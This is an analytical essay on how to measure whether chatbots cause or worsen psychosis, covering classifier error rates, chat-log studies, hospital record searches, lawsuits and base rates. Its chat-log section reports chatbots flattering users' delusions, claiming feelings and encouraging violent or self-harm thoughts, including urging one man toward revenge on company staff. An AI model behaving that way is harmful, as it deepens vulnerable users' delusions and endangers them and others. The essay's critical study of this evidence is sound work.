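OpenAI compares finding users who show signs of psychosis or mania to testing for a rare disease. Even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones, because healthy people far outnumber sick people. Suppose a classifier flags 700 users out of a million, or 0.07%, and catches 80% of those who show these signs.

| Other users it wrongly flags | False alarms | Correct flags | Users who really show signs |
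|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 600 | 750 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 500 | 200 | 250 |

In both rows, the classifier is right about at least 99.95% of the users who show no signs, but the true number of people is three times as high in one row as in the other.

Hand checks show that errors on this scale are realistic. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them. They then read every message the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flags for suicidal thoughts, but only 82 of the 133 for violent thoughts.

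The 51 false alarms about violence are at least 0.013% of the messages the model could have flagged. Even this small error rate is larger than the 0.01% of ChatGPT messages that OpenAI estimates show signs of psychosis or mania. Ordinary requests for recipes or code would probably cause fewer false alarms than these logs, which contain a lot of role-play and strong emotion. A classifier might also miss someone who refers to suicide only through euphemisms.

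The ratings of Claude conversations have a similar weakness. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but there are only four levels, so confusing "moderate" with "severe" counts as close agreement. Sharma and colleagues found about 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, of which about 1,140 were rated severe. If 600 of those were actually moderate, more than half of the severe ratings would be wrong.

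The choice of category can matter even more than the error rate. The medical news service epocrates reports OpenAI's 0.01% alongside a survey in which 72% of teenagers said they had used AI chatbots as companions. Both figures can be right, because the first is about emergencies and the second includes everyday companionship.

### Why logs don't show the cause

Someone who tells a chatbot that strangers are stealing their thoughts may have believed it for months. The chatbot may also have helped start the delusion or made an existing one worse. In UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, the psychiatrist Sarma calls this a "chicken and egg" problem, since heavy use may be a symptom of illness.

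The order of messages can help a little in tracing where a strange idea came from. If the idea first appears in the chatbot's reply, the user may have got it there. If the user raised it first, the chatbot didn't introduce it in that conversation, but it could still have strengthened it.

Updates to a chatbot could provide better evidence of its effect on users. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 in 2025 reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80% across several kinds of sensitive conversation, but the estimate doesn't cover what happened to the users. A company could test this by giving such an update to a random half of its users a month before the rest, then comparing how many people in each half later showed signs of delusion. Phang and colleagues argue that users should opt in to experiments on emotional well-being, but this would again limit the sample to volunteers.

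### Chat logs from people who came to harm

The 19 people Moore and colleagues studied exchanged more than 20,000 messages each on average, about 500 times as many as participants in the four-week Italian study of persuasion. Some shared their logs through a support group for people who say AI has harmed them emotionally, and some had already appeared in news stories. About four fifths of the conversations were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired.

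The logs show in detail how a delusion can develop. A user might suggest an idea about physics or consciousness, and the chatbot would praise it, elaborate on it and call it historically important. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots attributed grand significance to users or their ideas, and in 21.2% they claimed or implied that they had feelings or consciousness. Some users came to believe they had discovered how to travel faster than light. Others believed they had awakened a conscious being, and invented rituals to preserve its memory between sessions.

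Some of these users feared that the company would erase the chatbot, and that fear led to delusions about its developers. One man believed that OpenAI had killed his AI girlfriend and talked about killing people at the company. The chatbot told him to try to bring her back first and then to take revenge if he still wanted to. Across the logs, chatbots encouraged users' violent thoughts in about a third of cases. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested other help in 56% of cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%.

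This is strong evidence that a chatbot can keep reinforcing a dangerous belief over a very long exchange, even though a reassuring result from a ten-minute experiment might suggest otherwise. But the logs can't show how often this happens, because the researchers excluded those without signs of delusion.

The study also has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether flattery alone explains why the 19 came to harm. A novelist might talk to a chatbot all day about an imaginary world, get just as much flattery, and stay well. To find out what does explain the harm, researchers would need logs from equally heavy users who had no such problems.

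Even patterns within the logs are hard to interpret. After a message expressing romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. Romance may keep people talking, but people with a free evening may also be more likely to start a romantic conversation.

### What psychiatric records add

Researchers in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" or "ChatGPT" and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the patients, including 11 whose delusions got worse, according to PsyPost. They also found other patients whose chatbot use might have helped them, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

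The 38 patients are about 0.07% of those screened. This matches OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania, but the two figures measure different things. The search could find a case only if staff learned about the chatbot and chose to mention it, so the Danish study probably missed many patients. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who leads the research group, calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*. We also can't conclude that chatbots harm 38 out of every 126 patients who use them, since a nurse is more likely to record that a chatbot confirmed a patient's delusion than that it helped with an everyday task. The researchers say their study does not establish a direct causal relationship.

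A similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center covered records from December 2022 to April 2026. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* reports 73 patients with psychosis whose records mentioned AI in a relevant way. The researchers judged that 28 had "AI psychosis", while 17 had neutral interactions with AI. The other 28 had delusions about AI, but their records didn't show that they had ever talked to a chatbot. Delusions often involve the technology of their time, so a patient can have delusions about ChatGPT without having used it.

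Of the 28 patients with AI psychosis, 17 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode. The researchers classified the chatbot as an "amplifier" in 18 cases (64%), meaning that it made existing symptoms worse. At least 7 patients were therefore in both groups. Their illness was new to their doctors, but their symptoms may have begun before the chatbot became involved, so a first episode does not necessarily mean that the chatbot started the illness.

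Most of the Vanderbilt cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. A more sycophantic model could explain this, but so could the growing number of people using chatbots and the growing number of clinicians asking about them.

Individual case reports show the order of events more clearly. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who had withdrawn from other people and believed that online media contained coded messages for him. Doctors diagnosed psychosis and prescribed medication. He improved little over six weeks, and only then went from a few hours of games and social media to spending most evenings alone with an AI chatbot. His illness clearly came before the heavy use. The chatbot could still have made him worse, but anyone who looked only at his usage log might have assumed that it caused his illness.

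Other cases have several possible causes. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, doctors considered the chatbot a factor in the patient's deterioration, but not the main one.

Clinicians' impressions also vary with the patients they see. A forensic psychiatrist in California said that AI had intensified the delusions of 2 of the roughly 30 people she evaluated in a year for violent felony charges, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*. University of Michigan Medical School's *AI and psychosis* quotes a psychosis specialist who had not yet treated anyone whose illness a chatbot had triggered. The forensic psychiatrist's proportion is high, but everyone in her group had been charged with a violent crime and referred to a psychiatrist.

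### What lawsuits allege

Moore and colleagues report that two legal organisations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025, alleging harms that included addiction, delusions and suicide. *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* (Digital Trends) reports that people had filed at least 13 lawsuits alleging harm from GPT-4o by October 2026. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes another widely reported case, in which the parents of a 16-year-old from California allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life.

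These are allegations, and a complaint presents the evidence that best supports the person suing. If a case goes further, the court can require the company to hand over complete conversations, and each side can challenge the other's account. The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how many people have been harmed, because it also depends on whether families find the conversations and whether a lawyer thinks the case is winnable.

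In 2021 a British teenager broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle intending to kill the queen. Court records from his criminal case later showed that a chatbot had responded approvingly when he said he was an assassin and had supported his plan, according to Harvard Gazette (2026). This does not show whether he would have gone to the castle without the chatbot.

The same person can appear in a newspaper story, a lawsuit and a study of chat logs, so adding up the cases from each source could count some people two or three times.

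Cases from 2024 and 2025 may also overstate the danger of current models. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, ran more than 50,000 conversations between simulated users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. It found in August 2026 that newer models responded much better to obvious crises, though some still had trouble when a user wrote fiction or role-played about suicide. Because the users were simulated, the study could not test whether real people do better with the newer models.

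### Comparing the cases with ordinary rates of psychosis

Many people develop psychosis without talking to a chatbot. Long before chatbots became popular, a survey of 7,076 people in the Netherlands found that 1.5% had met the criteria for a psychotic disorder at some point in their lives. That is about twenty times OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.07%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since a person with a psychotic disorder may be well in a given week or may not mention their symptoms to ChatGPT. Still, 0.07% is not surprisingly high, and it could arise even if ChatGPT made no one ill.

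The same objection applies to case reports. Suppose 25 in every 100,000 people have a first episode of psychosis each year for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Among 1.2 billion users, that would be 300,000 people a year. Many of them would talk to a chatbot as they became ill, and some would receive replies that agreed with their delusions. So a few dozen such patients in hospital records, or even a few thousand, would not show that chatbots had made psychosis more common.

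However, this objection addresses only how many people become ill, and chatbots may also affect how severe the illness is. Someone who was going to develop psychosis anyway may still lose their job, stop taking medication or attack a neighbour because a chatbot confirmed their fears. Counting new cases of psychosis would miss that harm.

A low rate in the general population could also hide a large effect on heavy users. Suppose that 1% of people talk to a chatbot for hours every day, and that this raises their yearly risk of a first episode from 25 to 50 in 100,000. The national rate would rise by only 1%, which nobody would notice. But researchers who followed 100,000 heavy users for a year would expect about 50 cases instead of 25, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. They would still need to know about each person's sleep, isolation and psychiatric history before the heavy use began,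 because people who choose to use a chatbot this much may already have twice the usual risk.
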